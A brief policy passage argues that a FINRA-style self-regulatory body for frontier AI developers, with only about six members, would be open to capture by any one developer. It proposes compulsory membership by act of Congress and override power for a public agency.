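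FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single one can dominate it, but a body for frontier AI might have only six. Each would pay a large share of its budget, and together they would employ most of the experts it needed. If membership were voluntary, one developer could get a rule softened by threatening to leave, so Congress would have to make membership compulsory and give a public agency the power to overrule the body when it was too lenient.
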